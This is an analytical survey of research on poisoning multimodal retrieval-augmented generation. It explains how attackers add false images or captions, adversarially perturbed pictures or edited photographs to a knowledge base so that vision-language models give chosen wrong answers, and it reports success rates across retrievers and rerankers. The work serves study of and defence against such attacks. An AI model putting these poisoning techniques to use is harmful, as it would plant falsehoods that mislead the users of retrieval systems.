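# Poisoning attacks on multimodal retrieval-augmented generation: local and global strategies, and the defences tested against them

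## How does a system that retrieves images work, and where can poison enter?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches material from an external store, called the knowledge base, and a language model uses it to answer a question. Developers use RAG because a model's training data stops at some date and covers rare subjects thinly, whereas the owner of a knowledge base can add to it at any time. Multimodal RAG fetches both text and images, such as product photographs, captioned encyclopedia pictures and pages of reports. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, then writes the answer.

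An attacker who can add an entry to the knowledge base, such as a picture with its caption, may be able to change the answers that users receive. In a local attack, the attacker wants one chosen wrong answer to one question. For example, a seller might add a false product picture so that a shopping assistant misstates the colours a chair comes in. In a global attack, the attacker wants to spoil the answers to all questions, for example with an entry that makes an assistant reply "sorry" to every question. Both examples follow *MM-POISONRAG*, in which Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) built both kinds of attack against the same system.

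### One question, from embedding to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system runs every image in its knowledge base through an image encoder, which turns each image into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Many of these studies use CLIP, which also has a text encoder. Its developers trained the two encoders together so that an image and a fitting description receive similar embeddings. When a shopper asks which colours a certain brand's chairs come in, the text encoder turns the question into an embedding, and the retriever ranks the entries by how similar their embeddings are to it.

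The usual measure of agreement is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings q and v:

cos(q, v) = (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖)

The upper part multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the products. The lower part is the product of their lengths, and dividing by it makes the result depend only on their directions. The result runs from −1 to 1.

An example with two-number embeddings shows how the ranking works. The question is at (3, 4), the genuine photograph of the chair at (4, 3) and a photograph of a lamp at (4, −3). All three have length 5. The chair scores (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96 and the lamp scores (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, so the retriever ranks the chair first. The seller then adds a false picture whose embedding is (5, 12), with length 13. It scores (15 + 48) / (5×13) = 63/65, or about 0.97, and now ranks first. The genuine photograph still scores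 0.96, but an added entry only has to score slightly higher than its competitors to rank above them.

In practice, *Re-ranking the Context for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) points out, CLIP's similarity scores between two texts fall in a different range from its scores between a text and an image. This is a symptom of the modality gap, the separation between the regions where CLIP places texts and images.

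Many systems add a second check. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM Is a Strong Reranker*, whose pipeline Ha and colleagues adopted, found that CLIP does badly with rare names and specialist terms. On the benchmark MultimodalQA it placed the right picture somewhere in its first twenty for 98.26% of questions, but it was much weaker at placing it first or second. They therefore passed CLIP's best candidates to a reranker, a vision-language model that receives the question, a picture and its caption, and has to reply "Yes" or "No" on whether the picture is relevant. The candidate's new score is the probability of "Yes":

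p = e^y / (e^y + e^n)

where y and n are the raw scores the model gives to the two words. With y = 2 and n = 0, p is about 0.88. In Ha and colleagues' experiments with a reranker, the retriever hands over five entries and the reranker keeps one for a MultimodalQA question, or two for a question from WebQA, a benchmark whose questions often need two pictures. A false picture that came third in the first ranking can still finish first in the second, and one that came first can drop out.

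The generator, another vision-language model, then writes the answer from the question, the surviving entries and what it learned in training. None of these stages checks whether a picture or its caption is true.

### Four designs

The shopping assistant matches a text question directly to images. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vis-Poison*, also attacked systems of this design, but the generator in their systems receives only the picture. In Ha and colleagues' system the generator receives the caption as well, so a false caption can supply the wrong answer.

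In another design, the user supplies a picture along with the question, such as a photograph of a building and a request for its name. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied this design in *Poisoned-MRAG*, using knowledge bases of 481,782 and 335,135 image-text pairs. The retriever combines the user's picture and words into one embedding, does the same for each stored picture and its text, and compares the user's embedding with the stored ones. An attacker's entry therefore has to resemble the query in both picture and text, or resemble it so closely in one that the other matters little.

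Systems for searching documents often treat each page as a single image, which preserves the charts and tables that text extraction loses. The user asks in text, and the retriever compares the question with page images. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) set out to poison this design in *One Pic is All it Takes*. Some of the paper's embedding models use cosine similarity, as above. ColPali, a model built for document pages, instead produces one embedding for each patch of the page and one for each word or piece of a word in the question. Its score, MaxSim, finds the patch most similar to each piece of the question and adds up those similarities. *UNIDOC-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark for such systems, found that searching page images retrieved more of the relevant material than searching text passages, but with more irrelevant material mixed in, since a page contains more than a passage. A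 poisoned page has no separate caption, so any words on it are part of the image.

The fourth design searches written descriptions of images. A vision-language model writes a summary or caption when each image enters the knowledge base, and the retriever compares the question with the description's embedding. Lumer, Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Text-Based and Image-Based Retrieval in Modern Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation*, call this typical of current practice. On 40 questions about one company's earnings calls, they found that embedding the slides directly raised mean average precision, a score for how high the relevant items rank, by 13 percentage points over embedding summaries of them. The comparison is small, and the two methods also used different embedding models, so summarising may not account for the whole gap.

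Systems of this fourth design differ in what they do after the search. Lumer and colleagues' version gives the generator the summary, while the system in Riedler and Langer's *Beyond Text* (2024) searches the summaries but gives the generator the original images. Liang and colleagues attacked a system of the second kind. An attacker who supplies a picture to such a system does not write the summary that indexes it, but the generator still receives the picture itself, including details that the summary left out.

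A retriever can also compare the question with both the image and its caption. *Hidden in the Metadata* (Edemacu and Shokri, 2026) assumes a retriever that scores each entry as α times the question's similarity to the image plus (1 − α) times its similarity to the caption, with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, an entry with an image similarity of 0.2 and a caption similarity of 0.4 scores 0.3. Raising the caption similarity to 0.8 increases the score to 0.5 without any change to the image.

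### What the attacker can do and see

A threat model is a set of assumptions about an attacker. In the usual one here, the attacker can only add entries to the knowledge base. Ha and colleagues' attacker cannot alter existing entries, so the genuine picture stays in place and competes with the false one. In *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), a study of text-only systems from which later work takes much of its framework, the attacker also cannot see the existing contents. Liu and colleagues make the same assumption. Attackers add few entries. Zou and colleagues added five texts per targeted question to a store of 2,681,468, Liu and colleagues added five image-text pairs per question, and Shereen and colleagues added a single page image. Liang and colleagues' attacker adds one image per question and controls none of the text that goes with it.

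Edemacu and Shokri assume an attacker who can also rewrite the captions, tags or descriptions of existing entries, but not the images, as on a site that curates its pictures but lets contributors edit the text beneath them. This attacker is more powerful in one respect, because rewriting an entry can remove true information as well as add false information.

A less obvious assumption is that an attacker who prepares an entry for one particular question knows or can guess that somebody will ask it. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that most multimodal attacks rely on knowing the question in advance, and studies the harder case in which the attacker does not. Shereen and colleagues give their attacker a sample of likely questions, with answers and page images, from the same distribution as the real ones.

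Threat models also differ in how much of the system the attacker can inspect. An attacker with white-box access to a component has its internals and can compute how a perturbation, a small change to an image's pixels, would change its output. Black-box access means working without those internals. An attacker may have white-box access to some components and only black-box access to others. White-box access to the retriever lets the attacker move an image's embedding closer to a question's. With white-box access to the reranker, the attacker can raise the probability of "Yes", and with white-box access to the generator, the probability of a chosen reply. Ha and colleagues tested attackers with white-box access to none of the three, to the retriever alone, and to all three.

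Papers label the attacker's access differently. Zou and colleagues use "white-box" for access to the retriever only, and their attacker can never query the language model. Shereen and colleagues use it for full access to both retriever and generator. Liu and colleagues distinguish "full" from "restricted" access to the retriever, and in both cases the attacker does not know the generator. Two success rates labelled "white-box" can therefore come from attackers with quite different access. The retriever is probably the easiest component to inspect, because many systems use a published embedding model. Zou and colleagues cite Nvidia's ChatRTX, whose default retriever anyone can download.

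### Why an attack has to succeed twice

Zou and colleagues divided the attacker's task into two conditions, which Liu and colleagues and Shereen and colleagues then carried over to images. The retrieval condition requires that the system fetch the poisoned entry for the question under attack. The generation condition requires that the entry, once fetched, lead the generator to the attacker's answer. For a question Q, a poisoned entry P and the attacker's answer A, Liu and colleagues write:

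sim(f(Q), f(P)) > sim(f(Q), f(D)) for every genuine entry D

VLM(Q, P) = A

Here f produces the embedding and VLM is the generator. The first line is stricter than an attack needs, since a system that fetches three entries will also admit a poisoned one in third place. If there is a reranker, the entry must survive that stage too. The second line describes the generator's answer when P is the only entry it receives. Zou and colleagues reason that an entry that produces the attacker's answer by itself is also more likely to do so among other entries. This is a rule of thumb, and genuine entries retrieved with the poisoned one can still lead the generator to the correct answer.

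The two conditions can conflict. Zou and colleagues give the extreme case of a text that only repeats the question. The retriever will rank it very high, but it contains no answer to plant. A persuasive falsehood can also fail if it resembles the question too little for the retriever to fetch it. Liu and colleagues found this when they tested older methods on their image-text system. Entries with an explicit written instruction to give the wrong answer never reached the generator on one benchmark, InfoSeek, and accuracy stayed at 96%. An adaptation of Zou and colleagues' text attack, with generated pictures added, had a retrieval rate of 29% on the other benchmark, OVEN, and produced the attacker's answer for one of 50 questions (2%).

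The system can also retrieve a poisoned entry without giving the attacker's answer. In one of Ha and colleagues' local attacks on WebQA, the poisoned entry reached the generator for 99.8% of questions, but the replies scored only 23.0% for agreement with that answer.

Liang and colleagues measured the two conditions separately and then together, on 1,260 questions. In a knowledge base of 30,000 entries, the retriever most susceptible to the poisoned pictures ranked them first for 84.05% of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the poisoned picture directly, produced the attacker's answer for 69.5%. If the two events were independent, both would happen about 58.4% of the time. The highest combined rate for that generator, in the same knowledge base and design, was 58.97%. A defence that halved either figure would roughly halve the combined rate.

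### How the studies count success

Recall of the genuine entry is the share of the right material that the system still fetches. Ha and colleagues count entries, so if a WebQA question has two genuine pictures and the system fetches one, recall is one half. Edemacu and Shokri count questions, and fetching one genuine picture is enough for a question to count as fully recalled. When questions have several genuine pictures, the second method gives a higher figure for the same retrieved pictures.

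The retrieval rate of the poisoned entry is the share of attacked questions for which it reaches the generator. Ha and colleagues, however, divide by the number of poisoned entries they planted. If a global attack plants five and the generator receives one entry per question, the rate cannot exceed 20%, even if every retrieved entry is poisoned.

Accuracy is the share of questions that the system answers correctly, and it should be compared with the figure from before the attack. Ha and colleagues tested a system on MultimodalQA with CLIP as the retriever, LLaVA as the generator and no reranker. Without an attack, it retrieved the genuine image for 83.2% of the questions and answered 59.2% correctly. They had discarded every question that either of two models could answer without retrieval, which left 125 of 229. A generator depends most on retrieved material for the remaining questions,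 so poison should do the most harm there.

The rate of the attacker's answer is the share of attacked questions for which the system gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. It can stay low even when accuracy collapses, because the system may give a different wrong answer. Researchers judge a match in different ways. Ha and colleagues require the exact words on MultimodalQA and look for the key terms on WebQA. Liu and colleagues, and Liang and colleagues, use another model to judge whether the reply means the same as the attacker's answer. Edemacu and Shokri count a success when the reply appears word for word in the poisoned caption.

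Shereen and colleagues report the average similarity between the reply and the attacker's text, so a score of 0.8 means the two are close in wording or sense, not that the attack succeeded on 80% of questions. Their main generation figures come from trials in which they gave the generator the poisoned page themselves, and Liang and colleagues did the same for their separate generation rate. These figures measure only the generation condition, and an attacker would achieve them in practice only if the retriever fetched the poisoned entry every time.

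## How does poisoning images and text differ from poisoning text alone?

In a text-only system, the retriever ranks a passage by the same words that the generator later reads, so one text can meet both the retrieval condition and the generation condition. In PoisonedRAG, a local attack, Zou and colleagues made each poisoned text from two parts. The first repeats the question, which brings the text's embedding close to the question's. The second is a short false passage that leads the generator to the attacker's answer. This simple form of the attack needs no access to the retriever, because most retrievers will rate a text that opens with the question as similar to it.

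An earlier global attack targeted text retrieval. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues composed adversarial passages, which are strings of words tuned to rank highly for many questions at once. Liu and colleagues describe that work as deceiving the retriever without affecting the generation stage. Such a passage can push genuine material out of the results, but it does not make the model give an answer the attacker has chosen.

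When an entry pairs a picture with a caption, an attacker can falsify either or both, and the system may use them at different stages. If the retriever ranks entries by their pictures alone, a false caption doesn't affect the ranking, however closely it matches the question. A generator that receives the picture as input may also detect that the caption is wrong. But an attacker can alter a picture in ways that have no equivalent in text.

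### Words and pixels

An attacker who wants to make a text more similar to a question has to use a discrete search, which means choosing among separate alternatives. A text encoder takes words, or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary as input. With 50,000 pieces to choose from, a caption 20 pieces long can take about 10^94 forms, most of them gibberish. The attacker also can't blend two words, such as "three" and "five", to change the caption by a tiny amount. They can only try a replacement, measure the new similarity and keep the replacement if the score rises.

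A picture, by contrast, consists of brightness values that the attacker can raise or lower slightly. The version of CLIP that Ha and colleagues used takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels, each with three colour values, for a total of 338,688 values. Suppose, for illustration, that changing one value by one step changes the picture's similarity to the question by one millionth. Changing every value by one step, in whichever direction increases the similarity, would raise it by about 0.34, and a person would hardly see the difference.

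The gradient is the list of these individual effects. An attacker with white-box access to the encoder can compute the whole list at once, adjust every pixel slightly, and repeat. A limit on the total change keeps the picture looking much as it did. When Ha and colleagues adjusted their false pictures this way and left the captions unchanged, the system retrieved the poisoned entry for 88.8% of MultimodalQA questions, up from 36.0%.

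### A false caption in a system that ranks pictures

Ha and colleagues also tested whether poisoning the text alone would work in their system, where CLIP ranks entries by picture and ignores captions. They kept their false captions but paired them with different pictures. The table shows the results for 125 MultimodalQA questions, with CLIP passing one entry directly to LLaVA. Before any attack, the system answered 59.2% of the questions correctly.

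| Picture paired with the false caption | Poisoned entry retrieved | Attacker's answer given | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | 0.0% | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| Unrelated photograph | 0.0% | 5.6% | 58.4% |
| Genuine picture with random noise | 0.0% | 5.6% | 58.4% |
| Genuine picture, unchanged | 43.2% | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| False picture generated to match the caption | 36.0% | 22.4% | 41.6% |

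When the poisoned entry had a blank image, it never reached the generator, yet LLaVA still gave the attacker's answer to six of the 125 questions (4.8%). The model makes this mistake roughly that often without an attack, so the other figures in that column should be compared with this baseline.

When the poisoned entry contained the genuine picture, the system retrieved it for 43.2% of questions, but the attacker's answer was no more common than with the blank image. The genuine entry contains the same picture, so a retriever that compares only pictures cannot distinguish the two. It retrieved the genuine entry for 48.0% of questions, down from 83.2% before the attack. The paper says text-only poisoning causes no degradation in retrieval, which is wrong for this case, although the answers did not get worse. The exact split is doubtful because the two shares add up to 91.2%, more than the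 83.2% that two identical copies could account for.

The false caption failed here at the generation stage. LLaVA received the true picture with a false description and answered as well as before, as it would if it relied on the picture and gave the caption little weight. The last row supports this explanation. When the entry had a generated picture, the system retrieved it slightly less often but gave the attacker's answer far more often, because the picture now agreed with the false caption.

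Adding a reranker that reads captions made the text-only attack weaker still. The genuine entry and the copy with the false caption had the same picture, and the reranker selected the genuine entry for 58.4% of questions and the copy for 28.0%.

### The same caption under two rankings

One of Ha and colleagues' questions is how many characters appear in the painting *Twelfth Night*. The correct answer is three, but their false caption describes five. Suppose an attacker adds that caption with a blank image. The similarities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

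| Entry | Similarity of picture to question | Similarity of caption to question |
|---|---|---|
| The painting, with its true caption | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| A blank image, with the false caption | 0.10 | 0.85 |

A retriever that ranks by picture fetches the painting, which scores 0.30 against the poisoned entry's 0.10. A retriever that ranks by caption fetches the same poisoned entry instead, because its caption scores 0.85 against the painting's 0.70.

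A retriever that combines the two scores falls in between. With a weight of α on the picture and 1 − α on the caption, the entries score:

genuine: 0.30α + 0.70(1 − α) = 0.70 − 0.40α

poisoned: 0.10α + 0.85(1 − α) = 0.85 − 0.75α

The poisoned entry wins as long as α is below 3/7, or about 0.43. At 0.5 it loses narrowly, by 0.475 to 0.50.

The attacker can do better by attaching the false caption to a copy of the real painting. Both pictures then score 0.30, and the poisoned entry leads by 0.15(1 − α), so it wins whenever α is below 1. When α is 1, the entries tie, as they nearly did in Ha and colleagues' test with the genuine picture.

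Even if the poisoned entry ranks first, the system may not give the wrong answer. If the system passes only the picture to the generator, the generator never receives the number five from the caption. If it passes both, the attack works only if the generator follows the caption over the painting, which plainly shows three people.

### When picture and text share one embedding

Liu and colleagues' retriever searches with the user's picture and words combined. They adapted PoisonedRAG to this system by using an image generator to illustrate each false passage, so the attack is not strictly text-only. On the InfoSeek benchmark, the attack had a retrieval rate of 5% and never made the system give the attacker's answer.

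In Liu and colleagues' tests, the system fetches three entries per question, and the retrieval rate appears to be the share of those entries that are poisoned. When they left only one poisoned entry per question in a version of the attack that otherwise filled all three places, the rate was 33%.

Other tests in the same paper make it possible to separate the effect of the text from that of the picture. All four combinations below use a generated picture and a false passage. They differ in whether the text repeats the question and whether the attacker adjusted the picture's pixels to bring the entry closer to the user's query. The figures are retrieval rates for InfoSeek, then OVEN.

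| | Picture as generated | Picture with adjusted pixels |
|---|---|---|
| False passage alone | 1% / 3% | 42% / 71% |
| Question's words and false passage | 31% / 31% | 97% / 95% |

Each change helps, but neither alone fills nearly all the places in the retrieved results, as one would expect when the retriever uses both an entry's image and its text. On InfoSeek, the combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains because an entry counts only once it outranks its competitors.

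The table also casts doubt on the very low figure for PoisonedRAG. Repeating the question before a false passage achieved 31% here, against 5% for the PoisonedRAG adaptation on the same benchmark. The main difference seems to be that Liu and colleagues produced the PoisonedRAG passages from the question's words alone, but also used the user's picture for their own entries. A question such as "Which building is this?" does not identify its subject, so a passage written without the picture may describe the wrong building. The result of 0% shows that a text attack transferred without adaptation fails on InfoSeek, but it is weaker evidence about an attacker who has seen the picture and then changes only the text.

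A smaller test on 20 InfoSeek questions points the same way. Liu and colleagues used poisoned entries that contained an exact copy of the user's picture, and had the retriever search with either the picture or the words of the query. The poisoned entries made up 93% of the retrieved entries when the search used only the picture and 30% when it used only the words.

### Changing only the caption

Edemacu and Shokri built their attack, MM-MEPA, for systems in which captions affect the ranking. The attacker leaves every picture unchanged and supplies a false caption. For a question about what style of earrings the singer P. Susheela is wearing, for example, the false caption describes them as stud earrings.

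The caption has to resemble the question, but it should also suit the picture, because a system might reject entries whose two halves do not match. Edemacu and Shokri write this as a constrained optimisation problem. For a caption t with embedding f(t), a question embedding q and a picture embedding v, the aim is to:

maximise q · f(t), subject to v · f(t) ≥ τ

Here τ is the lowest acceptable similarity between caption and picture. Captions cannot be adjusted gradually, so a language model writes a batch of candidates that all contain the wrong answer. The procedure discards those below τ and selects the remaining caption most similar to the question. If τ is 0.25 and three candidates score 0.90, 0.82 and 0.75 against the question but 0.15, 0.27 and 0.30 against the picture, it discards the first and selects the second.

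The experiments used 230 questions from MultimodalQA and 2,511 from WebQA, with one planted caption per question, four retrievers and two generators. The generator received one entry for each MultimodalQA question and two for each WebQA question, with their captions. The experiments added false captions to a pool that still contained the true ones, although the threat model also allows an attacker to rewrite existing captions.

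| Benchmark and retriever | Genuine picture retrieved before attack | Poisoned caption retrieved | Attack success with BLIP-2 | Attack success with LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA, CLIP | 96.5% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 40.1% |
| MultimodalQA, FLAVA | 69.1% | 38.3% | 48.0% | 36.6% |
| MultimodalQA, OpenCLIP | 97.8% | 43.5% | 53.0% | 40.1% |
| MultimodalQA, SigLIP | 15.2% | 86.5% | 91.6% | 73.3% |
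| WebQA, CLIP | 66.1% | 89.1% | 64.5% | 52.4% |
| WebQA, FLAVA | 68.4% | 89.1% | 63.9% | 51.6% |
| WebQA, OpenCLIP | 78.5% | 94.1% | 66.7% | 54.7% |
| WebQA, SigLIP | 15.7% | 11.4% | 25.4% | 24.2% |

The paper's headline attack success rate of 91% comes from one combination, SigLIP with BLIP-2 on MultimodalQA. That retriever found the genuine picture for only 15.2% of questions before the attack, so the poisoned caption had little competition. With the other three retrievers, the success rate on the same benchmark ranged from 36.6% to 53.0%.

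Even these figures probably overstate the effect, because a short reply can match words in the false caption by chance and count as a success. With CLIP and BLIP-2 on MultimodalQA, the attack was counted as successful for 50.0% of questions, although the retriever fetched the poisoned caption for only 40.4%. The gap is wider with SigLIP on WebQA, where the success rate was 25.4% and the retrieval rate 11.4%. The paper gives no success rate for the system without poison, which would have shown how many such matches occur without an attack.

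The large loss of correct answers does not depend on this method of counting. With CLIP and LLaVA, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 41.3% on MultimodalQA and from 38.3% to 7.9% on WebQA. Rewording the questions made little difference to the attack. So false captions can do serious damage in a system that uses captions for both ranking and answering, even when the images are unchanged.

### Changing only the picture

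Liang and colleagues took the opposite approach in Vis-Poison. Their attacker starts with a genuine picture that answers the question and edits the detail the answer depends on. For example, when the question is what Rembrandt is holding in his *Self-Portrait as Saint Paul*, the attacker replaces his book with a sword. One model plans the edit, an image-editing model carries it out, and the first model checks whether the result supports the wrong answer. None of these steps requires access to the system under attack.

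Since most of the picture stays the same, its embedding changes little. Liang and colleagues compared 180 edited pictures with their originals. For 98.9% of the pairs, the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the embeddings was below 0.2.

The attack can also work when the retriever searches captions, if the system writes those captions itself. A model asked for a short summary of the painting will probably mention Rembrandt and the style of the portrait, but may omit what he is holding. The summary then still closely matches questions about the painting. The user's question later directs the generator to the hands, where it finds the sword. For 88.3% of the sampled pairs, the caption embeddings also differed by less than 0.2.

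Liang and colleagues divided their 1,260 questions equally among nine kinds of edit. They added each edited picture to knowledge bases of 1,000, 10,000 or 30,000 photographs from COCO or Flickr30k, two collections of everyday scenes. They tested nine models as caption writers, three retrievers that compare questions directly with pictures, and six generators. The generators received only the highest-ranked picture.

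Poisoned pictures ranked first less often in larger knowledge bases, where they competed with more photographs. With captions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the poisoned picture ranked first for 92.8% of questions among 1,000 COCO photographs and for 79.8% among 30,000. With captions by Llama 4 Scout, the figure fell from 81.1% to 57.2%. Across all the combinations with 30,000 photographs, the system both retrieved the poisoned picture and gave the attacker's answer for 40.16% to 65.40% of questions.

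The attack's success also depended on the kind of edit. When Liang and colleagues gave the generators the poisoned picture directly, changing colours produced the attacker's answer for 86.9% of questions on average, and replacing one object with another did so for 83.0%. The figure was 58.0% for changing the number of objects and 53.9% for changing the layout. They suggest that generators are worse at reading counts and spatial relations from a picture, which would also make planted evidence of those kinds less effective.

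The generators could already answer many of these questions correctly without a picture. The poisoned picture still changed their reply to the attacker's answer for 62.4% of those questions on average. Genuine pictures raised the generators' average accuracy from 49.3% to 83.6%, and a system that learned to ignore pictures would lose that gain.

Two features of the test favour the attacker. The first is that the edited image may not have had to outrank the genuine one. The paper does not state that the knowledge bases contained the genuine picture for each question, and COCO and Flickr30k would not normally include a particular Rembrandt. An edited portrait should easily outrank photographs of kitchens and street scenes, but it would rank much closer to its own original because the two have almost the same embedding. In Ha and colleagues' experiments, the genuine picture is always present.

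The success rates also depend on which edits were kept. Liang and colleagues attempted 6,046 edits and kept the 4,416 (73%) that passed the check, and their success rates cover only questions from this group. If the rejected edits counted as failures, a range of 40% to 65% would become roughly 29% to 48%. This is only an approximation, because the sample has equal numbers of each kind of edit and the full set does not. They argue that an attacker can check the pictures before adding any of them, so a failed edit never enters the system. That is reasonable for an attacker who can choose among many questions, but less so for one who needs to change the answer to a particular question.

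### How much does the ranking explain?

These results suggest that the effect of poisoning on retrieval depends on what the system ranks. If it ranks only pictures, a false caption does not affect what it retrieves. If it combines pictures and text, changing either one helps the attacker. If it ranks captions, an attacker who can write them can manipulate the ranking directly. When the system writes the captions from the pictures, an attacker can still influence the generator by altering the pictures, even if the captions omit the altered details.

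Liang and colleagues provide the best comparison of ranking methods because they tested the same edited pictures with two of them. With 30,000 COCO photographs, the poisoned picture ranked first for 66.75% to 84.05% of questions when the retriever compared questions with pictures, and for 57.2% to 79.8% when it compared them with generated captions. The evidence for attacker-supplied captions is weaker. Edemacu and Shokri do not report how they weighted pictures against captions, so we cannot tell from their results how much the caption has to count for the attack to work.

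Retrieval rates do not fully explain how much accuracy falls, however. Two studies, one by Ha and colleagues and the other by Edemacu and Shokri, paired false captions with genuine pictures, used CLIP to retrieve one entry for each MultimodalQA question and had LLaVA write the answer. The poisoned entry came first 43.2% of the time in the first study and 40.4% in the second. Accuracy did not fall in the first study, but it fell by 18.3 percentage points in the second.

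The difference must therefore arise after retrieval or from the material itself. The two studies used different questions and captions, and they may have presented the captions to LLaVA differently. Edemacu and Shokri's captions had to state the wrong answer exactly once, while Ha and colleagues wrote theirs partly as descriptions for generating a picture. Neither study tested the generator on the same poisoned entries with and without their captions, which would show how much it relies on the text when the picture contradicts it.

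## How does a local attack produce a chosen wrong answer?

A local attacker picks a question that users are likely to ask and a wrong answer for the system to give. For Ha and colleagues' question about the painting *Twelfth Night*, the true answer is three characters and the planted answer is five. The attacker needs an entry that outranks the real painting and leads the generator to answer five.

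Ha and colleagues built this attack in two forms, both of which add one entry per question. In the black-box form, the attacker knows nothing about the models inside the system and relies on a picture and caption that fit the question. In the other form, the attacker has white-box access to the retriever and also adjusts the picture's pixels to raise its rank.

### Making the false evidence

A language model, GPT-4, first generates a wrong answer and a caption for a picture that would support it. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then turns the caption into a picture. For *Twelfth Night*, the caption describes a painting of that title with five characters at a festive celebration. Another question is what the tennis player Virginia Ruzici is wearing around her neck. The genuine photograph shows a medal, but the false caption describes her wearing a scarf and adds a tennis event and a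 trophy for context.

CLIP doesn't use the caption when it ranks entries, but the caption determines what the generated picture shows. It can also give the generator facts that the picture can't, for example by identifying a woman in a scarf as Ruzici.

Without a reranker, the system retrieved the poisoned entry for 45 of the 125 MultimodalQA questions (36.0%). CLIP retrieved the genuine picture for 104 questions before the attack and 67 afterwards, so the poisoned entry displaced it for 37 questions. For the other eight of the 45, CLIP had already been retrieving a different wrong picture.

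A generated picture can outrank the real one this often without any adjustment to its pixels, probably in part because Stable Diffusion made it from a caption written to fit the question. The real picture existed before the question did and may match the question's wording only loosely.

Correct answers fell by 17.6 percentage points, to 41.6%. The attacker's answer appeared for 28 questions (22.4%), also 17.6 points above the 4.8% baseline from the blank-image test. These are net changes, but they suggest the attack mostly replaced correct answers with the planted ones and caused few other errors.

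### Raising the picture's rank

An attacker with access to the retriever starts from the same generated picture and caption. If I is the generated picture, I′ the altered version and Q the question, the attacker's aim is to:

maximise cos(f_I(I′), f_T(Q)), subject to ‖I′ − I‖ ≤ ε

Here f_I and f_T are CLIP's image and text encoders, and ε limits how far the altered picture may differ from the original. After each pixel adjustment, the procedure reduces any change that exceeds this limit to the limit itself. Suppose each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may move by at most 8 levels. A value that starts at 120 must then stay between 112 and 128. If a step takes it to 131, the procedure sets it to 128.

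Ha and colleagues describe the resulting noise as virtually imperceptible. The limit on the noise also helps meet the generation condition, because without it the procedure could turn the picture into a pattern that has a high CLIP score but no longer shows five people.

The perturbation serves only to get the poisoned entry retrieved. Its formula includes neither the wrong answer nor the generator, so the attacker still depends on the false picture and caption to change the reply. The results are consistent with this. The perturbation raised retrieval of the poisoned entry to 88.8% (111 questions) and the rate of the attacker's answer to 56.8% (71 questions), but the ratio of attacker's answers to retrieved entries hardly changed, from 62% in the black-box form to 64% with the perturbation.

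Correct answers fell to 11.2%, or 14 questions. For the remaining 40 questions, the reply matched neither the true answer nor the planted one. Some of these replies may have given the planted answer in different words, which would not count because MultimodalQA requires an exact match. In other cases the picture may not have shown what its caption described. Image generators often draw the wrong number of objects, and a picture with four or six characters would be poor evidence for an answer of five.

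### Adding a reranker

In these experiments, adding a reranker made the black-box attack more successful, even though a reranker assesses each candidate a second time. The table gives the results for MultimodalQA, first with LLaVA and then with Qwen-VL-Chat, another vision-language model, each serving as both reranker and generator.

| Model and reranking | Black-box: poisoned entry retrieved | Black-box: attacker's answer | Retriever access: poisoned entry retrieved | Retriever access: attacker's answer |
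|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, none | 36.0% | 22.4% | 88.8% | 56.8% |
| LLaVA, pictures only | 43.2% | 36.8% | 60.8% | 47.2% |
| LLaVA, pictures and captions | 55.2% | 40.0% | 74.4% | 48.8% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, none | 36.0% | 26.4% | 88.8% | 55.2% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, pictures only | 49.6% | 38.4% | 52.0% | 38.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, pictures and captions | 68.8% | 46.4% | 75.2% | 49.6% |

With a reranker, a poisoned entry only has to be among the first five in CLIP's ranking, rather than first. The false pictures and captions fit their questions closely, so the reranker tends to rate them as relevant, especially when it is also given the caption. The highest black-box result, 46.4%, comes from this setup with Qwen-VL-Chat.

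The perturbed pictures, by contrast, were retrieved less often. The attacker had computed the perturbation for CLIP, so there is no particular reason for it to work on another model. When LLaVA evaluated pictures alone, retrieval of the poisoned entry fell from 88.8% to 60.8%.

A reranker therefore removes most of the advantage of access to the retriever. With LLaVA, that access raised the share of answers that matched the attacker's by 34.4 points without a reranker, and by 8.8 points with a reranker that received pictures and captions. With Qwen-VL-Chat, the gain fell from 28.8 points to 3.2, and it disappeared when the reranker received only pictures. The paper's abstract gives an attack success rate of up to 56% "even under restricted access", but that figure is for an attacker with access to the retriever and a system without a reranker.

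Ha and colleagues also tested a mixed system, with LLaVA as the reranker and Qwen-VL-Chat as the generator. They describe the attack as less effective on this system because accuracy fell by less. On MultimodalQA, however, the mixed system was less accurate to begin with, and its accuracy after the attack was within two points of the all-LLaVA system's in every comparison, so using two different models gave little protection. On WebQA, the mixed system did clearly better in one of four comparisons, scoring 26.4% against 20.8% under the black-box attack with a reranker that read captions.

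### Cheaper captions and pictures

The default attack uses GPT-4 for captions and a large version of Stable Diffusion for pictures. Ha and colleagues repeated it with less capable tools. In one test, Mistral-7B, a much smaller open model, wrote the captions. In another, Stable Diffusion ran for half as many steps, which cut the time per picture from 8.8 to 4.9 seconds. In a third, DALL·E 3 made the pictures at a lower quality setting. These are the results without a reranker, with LLaVA as the generator.

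| Caption writer and image generator | Black-box: poisoned entry retrieved | Black-box: attacker's answer | Retriever access: poisoned entry retrieved | Retriever access: attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Stable Diffusion | 36.0% | 22.4% | 88.8% | 56.8% |
| Mistral-7B, Stable Diffusion | 25.6% | 11.2% | 100.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4, Stable Diffusion with half the steps | 33.6% | 21.6% | 100.0% | 59.2% |
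| GPT-4, DALL·E 3 at lower quality | 15.2% | 13.6% | 100.0% | 55.2% |

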